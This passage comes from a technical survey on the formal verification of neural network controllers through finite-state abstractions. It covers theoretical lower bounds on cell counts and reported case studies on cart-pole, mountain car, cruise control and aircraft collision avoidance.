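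The theorem's lower bound on distortion is about half the optimum. Since distortion falls with the square of the number of cells when n = 1, the true minimum number of cells is about 1.4 times the number the bound gives. This close match relies on an approximate value of the constant c, which strictly has to hold for balls of every size, including large ones that intersect many segments. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer argue that one can use the value for a single flat piece when the partition is fine, and they suggest requiring at least M^l cells for this. For runs of five states and a distortion of 0.0097, the best abstraction has 64 cells. The approximate constant gives a lower bound of 47 cells, and the strictly valid one gives 3.

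This matters for neural controllers because, with 100 pieces and ten states, the condition of M^l cells again means 10²⁰ cells. M^l is a worst-case count, and a real loop may have far fewer pieces, but someone would have to count them before using the tighter constant.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also tested a nonlinear system with three variables, using uniform grids of 10 to 100 intervals per axis and computing successors with interval arithmetic. The average distortion was generally about 100 times the lower bound. With three variables, a factor of 100 in distortion corresponds to a factor of 1,000 in cells, so an abstraction that met the bound exactly would need only 1,000 cells to match the distortion of the million-cell grid. They take this as a sign of how wasteful uniform grids can be. The bound could equally be loose, and nobody has built the better abstraction that would settle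 the question. The comparison also presumably uses the approximate constant. One component of this system has a slope of up to 5, which would make the strict lower bound about 400,000 times lower.

### Stable systems

How fast the lower bound grows with n depends heavily on the dynamics. The table gives the full theorem's bound for n independent copies of each of three maps, again with D = 0.01. The doubling map's column uses the approximate constant.

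| n | x' = x/2, runs of 5 states | x' = x/2, runs of 100 states | x' = x, any length | Doubling map, runs of 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 44 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 330 | 1 | 4,700 | 22 million |
| 6 | 15,000 | 2 | 804,000 | 250 billion |

For the contracting system the bound practically vanishes over long runs, and Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer show by construction that a small abstraction can indeed be accurate there. If every run converges exponentially to the origin, there is a Lyapunov function V that shrinks at each step to at most a times its previous value, for some fixed a < 1. They cut the state space into rings, where ring i holds the states with V between aⁱ and aⁱ⁻¹, plus one core cell around the origin. Every run moves inwards by at least one ring per step until it reaches the core. If the region has radius r and there are N rings, the average distortion over long runs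 is at most 4aᴺr².

For x' = x/2 on a ball of radius 1, V can be the squared distance from the origin, so a = 1/4. A partition into five rings and a core has six cells and reduces the long-run distortion to 0.004, whether the system has two variables or two hundred.

The ring model is accurate only on average over long runs. A ring fixes the state's distance from the origin but not its direction, so for the first few steps the model allows the state to be on the opposite side of the region. With six cells, the guaranteed distortion falls below 0.01 only once runs are about 3,300 states long. The ring model can be used to prove that the system never moves outwards and soon reaches the core, which is often valuable, but not that a run avoids an obstacle on one side.

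The cell count rises again when the abstraction must track particular regions. In *Formal Abstraction of Linear Systems via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions*, Ding, Lazar and Belta (2012) started from the same kind of rings for a stable linear system with two variables, using 11 rings, a core, and three polygons that the model had to track exactly. Their algorithm splits the rings until all the states in a cell move to the same next cell, which leaves no spurious paths. It produced 320 cells in 3 minutes on a 2011 laptop. In *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems*, Aydin Gol, Ding and colleagues (2012) extended the method to systems that switch between several stable linear modes, and noted that such splitting does not terminate in general. It terminates here because each step leads to a lower ring and the core needs no splitting.

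All of these constructions require a known Lyapunov function. For a loop with a neural network, one has to find the function and then prove that it decreases everywhere in the region, which is itself a verification problem.

### Which loops and which questions the theorem covers

The theorem covers deterministic systems with no choice of action. A closed loop with a trained controller has no such choice, because the controller is fixed. The dynamics must also be piecewise smooth. Networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are piecewise affine, so a ReLU controller combined with smooth physics qualifies. So does a controller that picks the highest-scoring of a few actions. The theorem does not cover the noisy models that Adams and colleagues study, or the task of designing a new controller, which Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer leave to future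 work. It also requires that the system never leave the region, which is not true of cart-pole when the cart can run off the gridded part of the track.

The lower bound depends strongly on the distribution of starting states. If all starting states lie in a box one tenth as long on each axis, the bound for x' = x falls by a factor of 10ⁿ. For n = 6, it falls from 804,000 cells to less than one.

A more important limitation for verification is that the theorem concerns average accuracy over all the state variables, and a proof may need much less. With six copies of x' = x², the earlier two-cell model has an average distortion of at least 2.9, hundreds of times the tolerance in the tables, but the proof about the first copy still works because the other five are irrelevant. A safety proof can also fail when the average distortion is small, if the model's errors are concentrated next to the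 obstacle. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), which builds abstractions for reinforcement learning from the same theory, also uses an average, but it gives conditions under which the average can still be used to assess the worst case.

So the theorem doesn't rule out a small abstraction for a particular safety property. It is most relevant when checking the property requires knowing every variable to a similar accuracy. Cart-pole is probably such a case, because the limits apply to the position and the angle, and each of these soon depends on its own velocity.

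### The older bound for dynamic programming

A much older lower bound concerns computing effort rather than model size. Dynamic programming finds the best achievable cost from every state by working backwards through time, much as one solves an IMDP. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) gives a lower bound on the number of queries an algorithm needs to find this cost to within ε. The systems it covers are noisy, with n state variables and m action variables, all between 0 and 1, and a cost t steps ahead is weighted by αᵗ. Each query returns either the cost at a chosen state and action or the probability density of moving from one chosen state to another under a chosen action. Neither function may change faster than a fixed rate.

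The answer is at least a constant times

(1 / ((1 − α)²ε))^(2n + m).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the decisive complexity result for decision problems with continuous states. The proof is an adversary argument. Each query specifies a current state, a next state and an action, so the space of possible queries has 2n + m dimensions. Chow and Tsitsiklis divide this space into small boxes of width δ. If the algorithm makes too few queries, it leaves many boxes unsampled. The adversary then adds small bumps to the density in some of those boxes and subtracts them in others, so that the system moves to low-cost states slightly more often. The algorithm receives the same answers as before and so gives the same output. But the true cost has changed by more than 2ε, so the output must be wrong for one of the two systems. The argument works for δ proportional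 to (1 − α)²ε, which gives the formula.

For a fixed controller, m is 0 and the exponent is 2n, the same as for the number of entries in a flat IMDP. Halving ε multiplies the number of queries by 16 for n = 2, by 256 for n = 4 and by 4,096 for n = 6. Known grid methods match the bound to within a constant factor, so no algorithm can improve on them by more than that factor for this class of problems. If the system has a fixed chance of jumping to a common set of states from anywhere, the bound loses one factor of (1 − α) but keeps the same exponent, so this property helps less than stability does in the ring construction.

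The bound is a worst case: for any given algorithm, some system in the class is hard. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer's lower bound, by contrast, applies to each system separately. The worst-case bound also assumes that the algorithm sees the system only through queries at single points. A verifier has the network's weights and the equations of motion and can bound them over a whole cell at once, so an adversary cannot hide a bump between query points. However, the bound covers algorithms that never build a grid, and it holds for average as well as maximum error. Chow and Tsitsiklis also argued that finding a nearly optimal controller is just as hard. In *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"* (2007), they withdrew their short argument for this as insufficient, though they still thought the claim most likely true.

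Economists, who solve many such problems, have looked for ways around the bound. In 1997 John Rust found a class of problems that a randomised algorithm solves in polynomial time. Bray (2022), in *A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"*, showed that in this class all but a vanishing fraction of the state variables must behave almost like independent, uniform random noise. The position of a cart does not behave this way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the general applicability of randomisation "remains debated".

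They describe a second approach, which is to train a neural network with few parameters to represent the cost function, until it nearly satisfies the equation that defines the optimal cost. This avoids storing a grid, but a small violation of the equation can come with a large error in the cost function. With α = 0.99, a cost function that is too high by 1 everywhere violates the equation by only 0.01. Dividing the largest violation by 1 − α gives a valid error bound, but a proof would need the largest violation over the entire state space, which cannot be determined from a sample of states.

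## Reported cases: neural controllers checked after training

Several groups have taken a network that had finished training, combined it with known equations of motion and built a finite model of the resulting loop. None of the networks below receives an input rounded to the cells, so the program has to work out what the network might do anywhere in a cell. (This step disappears if the controller receives only the rounded state.)

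### Cells built outwards from the start set

Bacci and Parker's 2022 study of randomised policies reports its runs in the most detail. Its program starts from the set of initial states, computes where the system can go in one step, and creates cells only there, rather than using a uniform grid. The model therefore leaves out most of the state space.

The cells are template polyhedra. A template is a fixed list of directions, and each polyhedron has one upper limit in each direction. Directions along the axes alone give boxes, and adding the diagonals gives octagons. For a third template, Bacci and Parker sampled states where the controller operates and picked directions that roughly follow the boundaries between its actions.

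The program treats each polyhedron as follows.

1. It draws 1,000 random states from the polyhedron and runs the network on them. If the probability of any action varies by more than a threshold φ across the sample, it splits the polyhedron.
2. If the sample varies by less than φ, the true range could still be wider, so the program computes guaranteed bounds with the two mixed-integer problems per action described earlier. It splits the polyhedron if these bounds are more than φ apart.
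3. For each remaining piece and each action, it computes a polyhedron that contains all possible next states. This becomes a new cell, and the transition to it carries the interval of action probabilities.
4. It repeats the process on the new cells until it reaches the horizon.

Each split runs along one of the template's directions, at the point that best separates the states where an action is likely from those where it is unlikely. A minimum thickness stops the program from cutting off very thin slices.

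The mixed-integer problems bound the network's raw scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. An action is most probable when its own score is highest and the other scores are lowest. These extremes may occur at different states, so the probability interval can be wider than the true range. With φ = 0.5, the probability of braking might run from 0.2 to 0.7 within a single piece, and the model allows the worst value every time.

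The new polyhedra need not line up with the old ones and often overlap them, so Bacci and Parker tested a shortcut they call a containment check. If a new polyhedron lies wholly inside one the program has already visited, the program reuses the larger one. This saves work, but the model then allows the state to be anywhere in the larger polyhedron.

The table shows the results for adaptive cruise control over 7 steps and the pendulum over 6. "Bound" is the upper bound on the probability of failure from the worst starting state.

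| Task and cell shape | φ | States, merged | Bound | Minutes | States, not merged | Bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, boxes | 0.5 | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Cruise control, octagons | 0.5 | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 | 5,895 | 0.12 | 52 |
| Cruise control, chosen directions | 0.5 | 4,045 | 0.53 | 34 | 6,178 | 0.16 | 48 |
| Cruise control, boxes | 0.33 | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
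| Cruise control, octagons | 0.33 | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Cruise control, chosen directions | 0.33 | 9,234 | 0.47 | 70 | 14,626 | 0.038 | 113 |
| Pendulum, boxes | 0.5 | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 | 16,695 | 0.057 | 69 |

The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and all runs used a four-core 4.2 GHz PC with 64 GB of memory. Each run was limited to three hours. Bacci and Parker say the horizons are typically the longest they could check within that limit.

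Without merging, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.33 made the cruise control model between 2.4 and 2.9 times as large and cut the bound to about a quarter. Merging cut the time by up to 60%, but with the chosen directions it raised the bound from 0.038 to 0.47. Bacci and Parker suspect these directions produce large polyhedra that eventually overlap the unsafe region. Octagons gave the lowest bound in every setting, probably because one of their diagonal directions measures the gap between the two cars, while a box limits each car's position separately.

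### Why the pendulum stopped at six steps

The pendulum has only two state variables, and its starting set is small, with angles within 0.05 radians (about 3°) of upright and speeds between −0.05 and 0.05. Six steps still took more than an hour. With a smaller φ or other cell shapes, the runs exceeded the limit. Bacci and Parker attribute this to the number of cells and the time needed to solve the mixed-integer problems.

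The number of cells is so high because the model branches like a tree, with each cell leading to one new cell for every combination of piece and action. If the pendulum's model grew evenly from a single starting cell, it would have to grow by a factor of about 5 per step to reach 16,695 states in six steps. At that rate, a seventh step would bring the runtime to nearly six hours. The same calculation gives a factor of about 4 for the largest cruise control model.

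Building cells on demand avoids covering the whole space, but the model can grow exponentially with the horizon. A uniform grid has the same number of cells for any horizon, and a longer horizon only adds passes through the stored transitions, though the guarantee may become vacuous. *Pendulum* in Gymnasium has a time step of 0.05 seconds, so if Bacci and Parker kept it, their guarantee covers 0.3 seconds of motion. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still lists long horizons among the open challenges.

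The cruise control results provide little evidence about four-dimensional problems. The lead car's speed is constant, so the task's four variables reduce to the gap, which starts between 3 and 10 metres, and the follower's speed, which starts between 26 and 32 metres per second. In effect, both rows are about two-dimensional sets.

A third task shows that the size of the starting set also matters. A ball loses 10% of its energy at each bounce, and the controller has to keep it bouncing by hitting it downwards at the right moments. With boxes, merging and φ = 0.1, checking 20 steps took one minute and 411 states when the ball's initial speed lay between −0.1 and 0. For speeds between −1 and 1, a range 20 times as wide, the check took 30 minutes and 7,796 states, and the bound rose from 0 to 0.63. Octagons brought the bound back to 0 in 33 minutes, so the controller was safe from the larger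 set.

### The group's earlier studies

Two earlier studies used similar programs on the same kind of PC. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) considered a network that always picks the same action in the same state. The hardware is faulty and carries out each action twice with probability 0.2. The program keeps halving each box of states until the network provably chooses one action in each piece. The model needs no probability intervals because the fault probabilities are known exactly.

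Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, dropped probabilities and asked whether the system can ever reach a bad state. Their program computes the set of states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, as a union of template polyhedra. If a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, the system can never leave that union. If the union contains no bad state, the controller is safe for all time.

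| Study | Task | Variables | Horizon | Model size | Time | Controllers proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Pendulum | 2 | 7 steps | 160,000 states, 225,000 after refinement | about 50 min | none counted |
| 2020 | Cart-pole | 4 | 7 steps | 75,000 states | about 30 min | none counted |
| 2021 | Bouncing ball, boxes | 2 | unlimited | 477 polyhedra | 40 s | 11 of 11 |
| 2021 | Cruise control | 6 | unlimited | 610 polyhedra | 171 s | 20 of 22 |
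| 2021 | Cruise control, sensor error | 6 | unlimited | 337 polyhedra | 124 s | 5 of 22 |
| 2021 | Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | 4 | unlimited | 125 polyhedra | 174 s | 3 of 6 |
| 2021 | Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | 4 | unlimited | 18 polyhedra | 67 s | 4 of 6 |

The 2020 sizes are the upper end of the reported range. The 2021 sizes and times are averages over the controllers that the program proved safe within its 300-second limit.

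In the 2020 study the cart-pole model was less than half the size of the pendulum model, although cart-pole has twice as many variables. It can be smaller because it covers only the states the system can reach from the starting set in seven steps, which is 0.14 seconds of cart-pole motion at Gymnasium's standard step of 0.02 seconds. The number of states is also a poor guide to the runtime. The pendulum took under 20 milliseconds per state in 2020 and about 250 milliseconds in 2022, with a randomised policy and exact bounds.

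The cruise control proofs in 2021 needed 467 steps on average before the set stopped growing, and they took about three minutes. In 2022 the program completed only 7 steps in up to three hours. The tasks differ in their starting sets and networks, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the 2021 work proved that a bad state is unreachable, while the 2022 work bounded a probability. A program proving unreachability can discard any polyhedron that lies inside an earlier one without weakening the result. Doing the same when bounding a probability makes the bound looser, because the bound depends on how likely each branch is and how many steps remain. A randomised policy also gives every action some probability in every state, so each cell has at least one successor per action.

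The 2021 study also helps estimate how tight the 2022 bounds are. Its cruise control steps last 0.1 seconds, so seven steps take 0.7 seconds if the 2022 version uses the same length. In the worst starting state, the cars are 3 metres apart and the follower is 4 metres per second faster. Even at full acceleration, the follower closes the gap by only 3.01 metres in that time. A crash would then be barely possible, and only if the car started at or very near this state and the policy accelerated at almost every step. The real risk would be close to zero for any policy that usually brakes there, and the computed bounds of 0.03 to 0.62 would be almost entirely due to the coarseness of the model.

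### Dropping variables that the property does not need

The proofs for unlimited time on cruise control and cart-pole depended on templates Bacci and colleagues designed by hand. On cruise control, boxes fail because they do not track the gap between the cars, so the computed set soon includes a crash. Octagons track the gap but also limit each car's absolute position. Because both cars keep driving forward, the set keeps moving and never falls inside the earlier ones. The custom template contains only the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the follower's acceleration. With the lead car's speed constant, three quantities vary instead of six.

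For cart-pole, Bacci and colleagues removed the limit on the cart's position and required only that the pole not lean too far. Their template bounds the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not the cart's position or velocity. This works because the equations for the pole's motion depend on the angle, the angular velocity and the action, but not on where the cart is or how fast it moves. The network takes the cart's position and velocity as inputs, however, so the proof has to hold for every value of both. This demanding requirement may be one reason why only three or four of the six controllers passed. With the usual limit on the cart's position, this template could not be used to verify the task.

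Shorter steps helped in the cart-pole runs, but on the taxiing aircraft's grid, the guarantee was lost at a higher control frequency. A grid rounds the set outwards to whole cells at every step, however short, whereas the cart-pole polyhedra are not tied to fixed cells. With steps of 0.001 seconds, each new set also nearly coincides with the previous one, so a small change is probably enough to bring it inside the earlier sets.

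The program proved 20 of 22 cruise control controllers safe, but only 5 once the sensors could be off by up to 0.05. Bacci and colleagues interpret this as most of the controllers becoming unsafe. The results don't establish that, because the program gives no answer when its enlarged set touches a bad state or time runs out. Some of the 17 unproved controllers may be safe, but with proofs that became too hard for the program.

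### Mountain car

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divide the whole state space into cells. For each cell, a network verification tool finds every action the network could produce there. The method then treats all of these actions as possible throughout the cell, computes which cells they lead to, and tracks the set of reachable cells step by step.

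A mountain car network with five hidden layers of 30 units was trained to imitate a controller computed on a 100 × 100 grid, and it chose the same action as that controller 97.8% of the time. The property to be proved was that the car reaches the top from every possible starting state. A cell that can lead to itself would block this proof, so every such cell was split until none remained. This produced 341,523 cells, as many as a uniform grid with about 584 cells per axis.

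The small cells cluster where the car moves slowly, at the bottom of the valley, and on a stretch of the right-hand slope where full throttle only just overcomes gravity. To limit spurious transitions, Julian and Kochenderfer also bounded the difference between the new velocity and the new position. In this version of the task, the new position depends on the old velocity, which cancels out of the difference. The added bound turns the box into a slanted polygon that captures much of the link between position and velocity that the box misses.

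They compared three ways to find the possible actions in each cell, each on a single processor.

| Method | Time | Actions found, all cells | Guaranteed complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples per cell | 173 s | 344,126 | no |
| ReluVal | 73 s | 344,127 | yes |
| Reluplex | 57,360 s | 344,130 | yes |

ReluVal bounds the network's output by passing intervals through its layers and splitting them where necessary. Reluplex searches for a counterexample with a method adapted from linear programming. The sampling method missed one action in one cell, and Reluplex found three actions that occur only just outside a cell's boundary. The results were otherwise the same, but ReluVal was almost 800 times as fast as Reluplex.

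The network had 344,127 possible actions across 341,523 cells, so fewer than 1% of the cells had more than one. At this resolution, nearly all of the spread in the reachable set came from the physics and the rounding to cells rather than from the network.

Tracking the reachable set took only a few seconds. The set shrank until only the goal was left, which proves that the car always gets there. Julian and Kochenderfer then added a disturbance to the throttle, which without it takes the value −1, 0 or 1. The proof succeeded for disturbances up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulations with the disturbance always opposing the car, the car still reached the goal at disturbances up to 0.5. They attribute part of this gap to over-approximation and expect smaller cells to narrow it.

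Peper and colleagues (2026) used a much coarser grid for the mountain car, the 100 × 100 grid described earlier. The controller was a small Q-network, trained for 5,000 attempts, that estimates the long-run reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. For every cell, they checked whether a car starting there eventually passes position 0.5. The share proved is a fraction of only those cells from which a separate analysis on a dense grid suggests that the car succeeds.

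| How the successors are found | Build time | Checking time | Share proved | Share proved after loop removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.18 s | 0.16 s | 83.6% | 89.5% |
| Polytopes | 2.5 s | 0.26 s | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| Random samples | 2.2 s | 0.14 s | 90.0% | 93.3% |

The last row has a weaker guarantee. It is based on about 1.4 million samples, or 145 per cell, and gives 99% confidence that the missing transitions have a total probability below 0.01. Transitions covering an area of up to 100 cells could still be missing.

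The first two rows also have a gap, because Peper and colleagues describe how to bound smooth physics over a cell but not how they bounded the network's choice of action, which changes abruptly. Building the model with boxes took 18 microseconds per cell, compared with about 210 for ReluVal alone in the 2019 study. Different hardware and a smaller network may explain the difference, but the program may also have run the network at only a few points in each cell. In that case, it could have missed an action, and the result would not be a strict proof.

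The two studies are hard to compare directly because the engine in the 2019 version is 50% stronger and the networks differ. But the 2019 proof covered every starting state and used 34 times as many cells. Peper and colleagues' refinement run stopped at about 6,500 cells, took 149 minutes with polytopes, and reached a proved share of only 42%. The 2019 study split cells in a similar way, but succeeded only because it kept splitting them until no cell could lead to itself.

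For comparison, Peper and colleagues ran the same procedure on a vehicle with three variables and a hand-written controller that used no neural network. With 60 intervals per axis, or 216,000 cells, building a model took 9 seconds with boxes and 162 seconds with polytopes. Both methods proved success for 22% of the cells that should succeed. Since the controller had no network, the low share must have other causes, presumably including the coarser grid and the harder task, which requires the vehicle to avoid an obstacle as well as reach a goal.

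### Aircraft

The largest partition in these studies is for an aircraft collision avoidance system. Julian and Kochenderfer built a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X. The simplified system uses four variables.

- The altitude difference between the two aircraft, from −3,000 to 3,000 feet.
- The aircraft's own climb rate, from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute.
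- The time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally, from 0 to 40 seconds.
- The previous advisory, which is one of nine, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

The system uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each has five hidden layers of 20 units. Every second, the network for the previous advisory scores the nine possible advisories, and the system issues the highest-scoring one.

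The partition has 3.65 million cells (230 × 43 × 41 × 9). Only the first two variables are continuous and need a grid, which has 230 intervals for altitude, finest near zero, and 43 for climb rate. The time counts down in whole seconds, so it takes 41 values without rounding. The largest model therefore consists of 369 (41 × 9) copies of a two-dimensional grid with fewer than 10,000 cells.

Checking nine advisories in each cell took 32.8 million queries. Reluplex needed 175 processor-hours for them, or about 0.02 seconds per query. The program then started from every altitude difference and climb rate at 40 seconds, with no advisory in force, and followed the reachable cells down to zero seconds. None of them had the aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically, so the system always prevents a near collision under the study's assumptions. These include that the other aircraft flies level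 and that the pilot responds at once, with an acceleration within set limits of at most a third of gravity. The proof fails if the pilot may accelerate at up to half of gravity.

The proof also fails if the pilot may take up to three seconds to respond. Suppose the aircraft is slightly below the other one and still climbing when the system advises the pilot to descend. The aircraft may end up above the other one, and the system then switches to "climb" just as the pilot begins to descend. This can repeat until the two nearly collide. Julian and Kochenderfer added a penalty that prevents the system from reversing its advice more than once, and the proof succeeded again. To model the delay, the program kept track of the recent advisories that could have led to each cell, which adds computation but no continuous variable.

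The taxiing aircraft from ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues has a grid in only two variables, but its network has two more inputs, which represent differences between camera images of the same scene and range from −0.8 to 0.8. The grid does not include these inputs, so the bounds for each cell must hold over their whole range. This gives the network a four-dimensional input region in each cell, which may add to the verification tools' difficulty. With one action per second, and under the same unconfirmed network bounds as before, every start within 10 metres of the centre line and 10° of its direction leads to a small region around the centre within 20 seconds.

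### What a reported size can show

A case report can show that someone has checked a problem of a certain size, and later work doesn't change that. To compare sizes across cases, it helps to count the continuous quantities that vary in each one rather than the variables in the task's description.

| Case | Variables in the description | Continuous quantities that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2020 and 2022 | 2 | 2 |
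| Mountain car, 2019 and 2026 | 2 | 2 |
| Taxiing aircraft, 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| Cruise control, 2022 | 4 | 2 |
| Collision avoidance, 2019 | 4 | 2 |
| Cart-pole, 2021 | 4 | 2 |
| Cruise control, 2021 | 6 | 3 |
| Cart-pole, 2020 | 4 | 4 |

Only the 2020 cart-pole study handled four state variables, and it covered seven time steps. The cruise control case has six variables, but its structure removes half of them, so it doesn't show that these methods work beyond five dimensions. Someone also had to notice that structure and write the template for it.

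None of these reports shows that a larger case was impossible. A run that exceeds three hours on a four-core PC shows only that one program was that slow on that machine, with one choice of φ and cell shape. The time can depend heavily on the software. For the mountain car, changing the verification tool cut it from 16 hours to 73 seconds on the same cells. If ReluVal had been faster by the same factor on the collision avoidance networks, the 175 processor-hours would have been about 13 minutes.

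The reports do not isolate the effect of the state dimension. Bacci and colleagues write that runtime increases with the number of variables, but their three tasks also differed in physics, networks and templates. Four-variable cart-pole took 174 seconds with one time step and 67 with another, and six-variable cruise control took 171. In the 2020 study, the task with more variables took less time.

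Selection also affects which cases are reported, because researchers choose tasks that their programs can finish and rarely publish their failures. Julian and Kochenderfer warned in 2019 that smaller cells can cause an explosion in their number, especially in higher dimensions. They left higher-dimensional problems to future work and reported no attempt at one. The absence of a published case with six independent variables could mean that people tried and failed, or that they calculated the cell count and decided not to try.

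## Reported cases: controllers that see only the cell

A designer can fix a grid before training and put a rounding step in front of the network, so that the network's input is the cell containing the state. Every state in a cell then gets the same action, which can be found by evaluating the network once instead of bounding its output over the cell.

In the earlier mountain car cell, the network would receive the ends of the position interval (−0.498 and −0.480) and of the velocity interval (0 and 0.0014), and return one action, such as "push left", for the whole cell. The rest of the construction stays the same. The program needs no access to the network's weights, so the size and type of the network hardly matter.

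The rounding step has to stay in place on the real system, because the proof covers the network and the rounding together. Rounding also weakens the controller. In the earlier example x' = x + u, an ordinary controller with u = −x/2 moves the states between 0.4 and 0.6 to between 0.2 and 0.3, which halves their spread. A controller that receives only the cell applies u = −0.25 to all of these states and moves them to between 0.15 and 0.35, which leaves their spread unchanged. Two states in the same cell get the same input, so only the physics can bring them closer together. However, the range of 0.15 to 0.35 is exact, whereas bounding the ordinary controller and the physics separately gave 0.1 to 0.4 for a true range of 0.2 to 0.3.

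### Training on cells

Van der Velden (2020), in *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers*, had already alternated between training a network and checking it on a finite model, to replace the large look-up tables that grid-based controller design produces. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) applies the idea to standard reinforcement learning. During training, the simulated system moves from exact state to exact state, and only the network's input is rounded. The network takes the lower and upper end of each interval, so it has 2n inputs instead of n. The training algorithm needs no other change.

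To check the trained controller, the program computes the cells reachable from the initial cells, up to a limit of 10 million. A standard model checker then tests the property on the resulting model. The table shows the runs without disturbances. The platoon is a line of four cars that must not collide. All runs used a 32-core workstation.

| Task | Variables | Cell width | Start set | Cells visited | Time | Result |
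|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 wide on each axis | 1,100 | 2 s | proved |
| Mountain car | 2 | 0.00001 (position), 0.000001 (velocity) | positions −0.5001 to −0.5, at rest | 1.3 million | 19 min | proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.001 | 0.01 wide on each axis | 10 million | 4.1 h | stopped at limit |
| Platoon | 7 | 0.01 or 0.001 | 0.1 or 0.01 wide | 10 million | 6.0 h | stopped at limit |

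The last two runs found no violation among the cells they visited, but that isn't a proof, because the unvisited cells could contain one. For the platoon, the limit was far too small. At the widths used for training, the start set is 10 cells wide on each of the seven axes, or 10⁷ cells in total. If the program began with all of them, it reached the limit before following the cars for a single step.

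The proofs for the two smaller tasks cover only a small range of starting states. Gymnasium starts the mountain car anywhere between −0.6 and −0.4, a range 2,000 times as wide as the one in the proof. A full grid at these cell widths would have about 25 billion cells (180,000 × 140,000), so the run visited about one cell in 19,000. With a disturbance of up to 0.0001 in position at each step, the number of cells tripled to 3.9 million and the time rose to about an hour.

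An appendix describes a cart-pole experiment with several cell widths and a limit of 1 million cells. The first property required the pole to stay indefinitely within 12° (0.209 radians) of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The second relaxed the angle limit to 12.6° (0.22 radians).

| Width in position, velocity, angle, angular velocity | Cells visited | Time | Limit of 12° | Limit of 12.6° |
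|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | 450,000 | 12 min | fails | fails |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | 510,000 | 13 min | fails | proved |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | 350,000 | 8 min | fails | proved |
| 0.001 on all axes | 1 million | 23 min | stopped at limit | stopped at limit |

Cart-pole with all four variables and the limit on the cart's position has a complete proof, with the equivalent of 24 cells per axis. The proof needed a slightly looser angle limit and presumably the same small start set as before. Gymnasium starts the cart-pole within 0.05 of zero on each axis, a region 10,000 times as large as that set.

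The third row has finer cells than the second but fewer of them, probably because each row has its own network, trained at that cell width, and some networks keep the pole closer to upright than others. The table is therefore a poor guide to how the cell count depends on cell width for a fixed controller.

Coarse cells also reduced performance on some tasks. The pendulum trained equally well at all three widths tested, but the mountain car and cart-pole did better with finer cells. With cells 0.01 wide on every axis, the cart-pole's reward was well below that of an ordinary network, and narrowing the cells to 0.001 on the angle axis alone closed most of the gap. With the finest cells, all four tasks reached about the same reward as ordinary training, though the mountain car and the platoon took longer to reach it.

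### Splitting cells and retraining

Choosing cell widths by hand is difficult because cells that are too wide degrade the controller, while cells that are too narrow can be more numerous than the program can handle. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) automates the choice. It trains a network on coarse cells and checks the required properties. If a property fails, it splits the cells where the violation occurs and trains again on the new partition, repeating until every property passes.

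Halving a cell on every axis would replace it with 2ⁿ pieces, or 16 for cart-pole. The program splits only along the variables that the property mentions, which for cart-pole are position and angle, giving four pieces. For the property "the car eventually reaches the top", it splits only the position, and the velocity intervals keep their initial width. It doesn't check whether a violation is real before splitting, because a cell does not record which starting state led to it. Jin and colleagues accept the extra rounds of training this causes.

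For large models, the program can also merge all cells that agree on the variables in the property. This is sound, but it loses too much information to prove some properties. The mountain car passes the same positions in both directions on its way up, so a model that tracks only position contains an endless path back and forth, and "eventually reaches the top" fails in that model. Merging is more useful for properties that say something never happens.

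For each task, Jin and colleagues also trained an ordinary network of the same size and checked it with Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes the reachable set forward in time using polynomial approximations of the network. The table shows the average checking time per round and the average reward over 100 attempts. B1 and B2 are standard nonlinear test systems, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside.

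| Task | Variables | Hidden layers | Time, cell-trained | Time, Verisig 2.0 | Reward, cell-trained | Reward, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, reach the top | 2 | 2 × 16 | 27 s | 46 s | −112 | −116 |
| Mountain car, reach the top | 2 | 2 × 200 | 29 s | 62 min | −110 | −111 |
| Pendulum, stay within 90° | 2 | 3 × 128 | 1.2 s | not supported | −131 | −133 |
| B1, reach the target | 2 | 2 × 20 | 89 s | 4.6 s | −120 | −120 |
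| B2, reach the target | 2 | 2 × 20 | 1.2 s | no answer | −29 | −26 |
| Cart-pole, fixed number of steps | 4 | 3 × 64 | 54 min | not supported | 500 | 500 |
| Tora, fixed number of steps | 4 | 3 × 100 | 19 min | 21 min | 50 | 50 |
| Tora, fixed number of steps | 4 | 3 × 200 | 21 min | 114 min | 50 | 50 |

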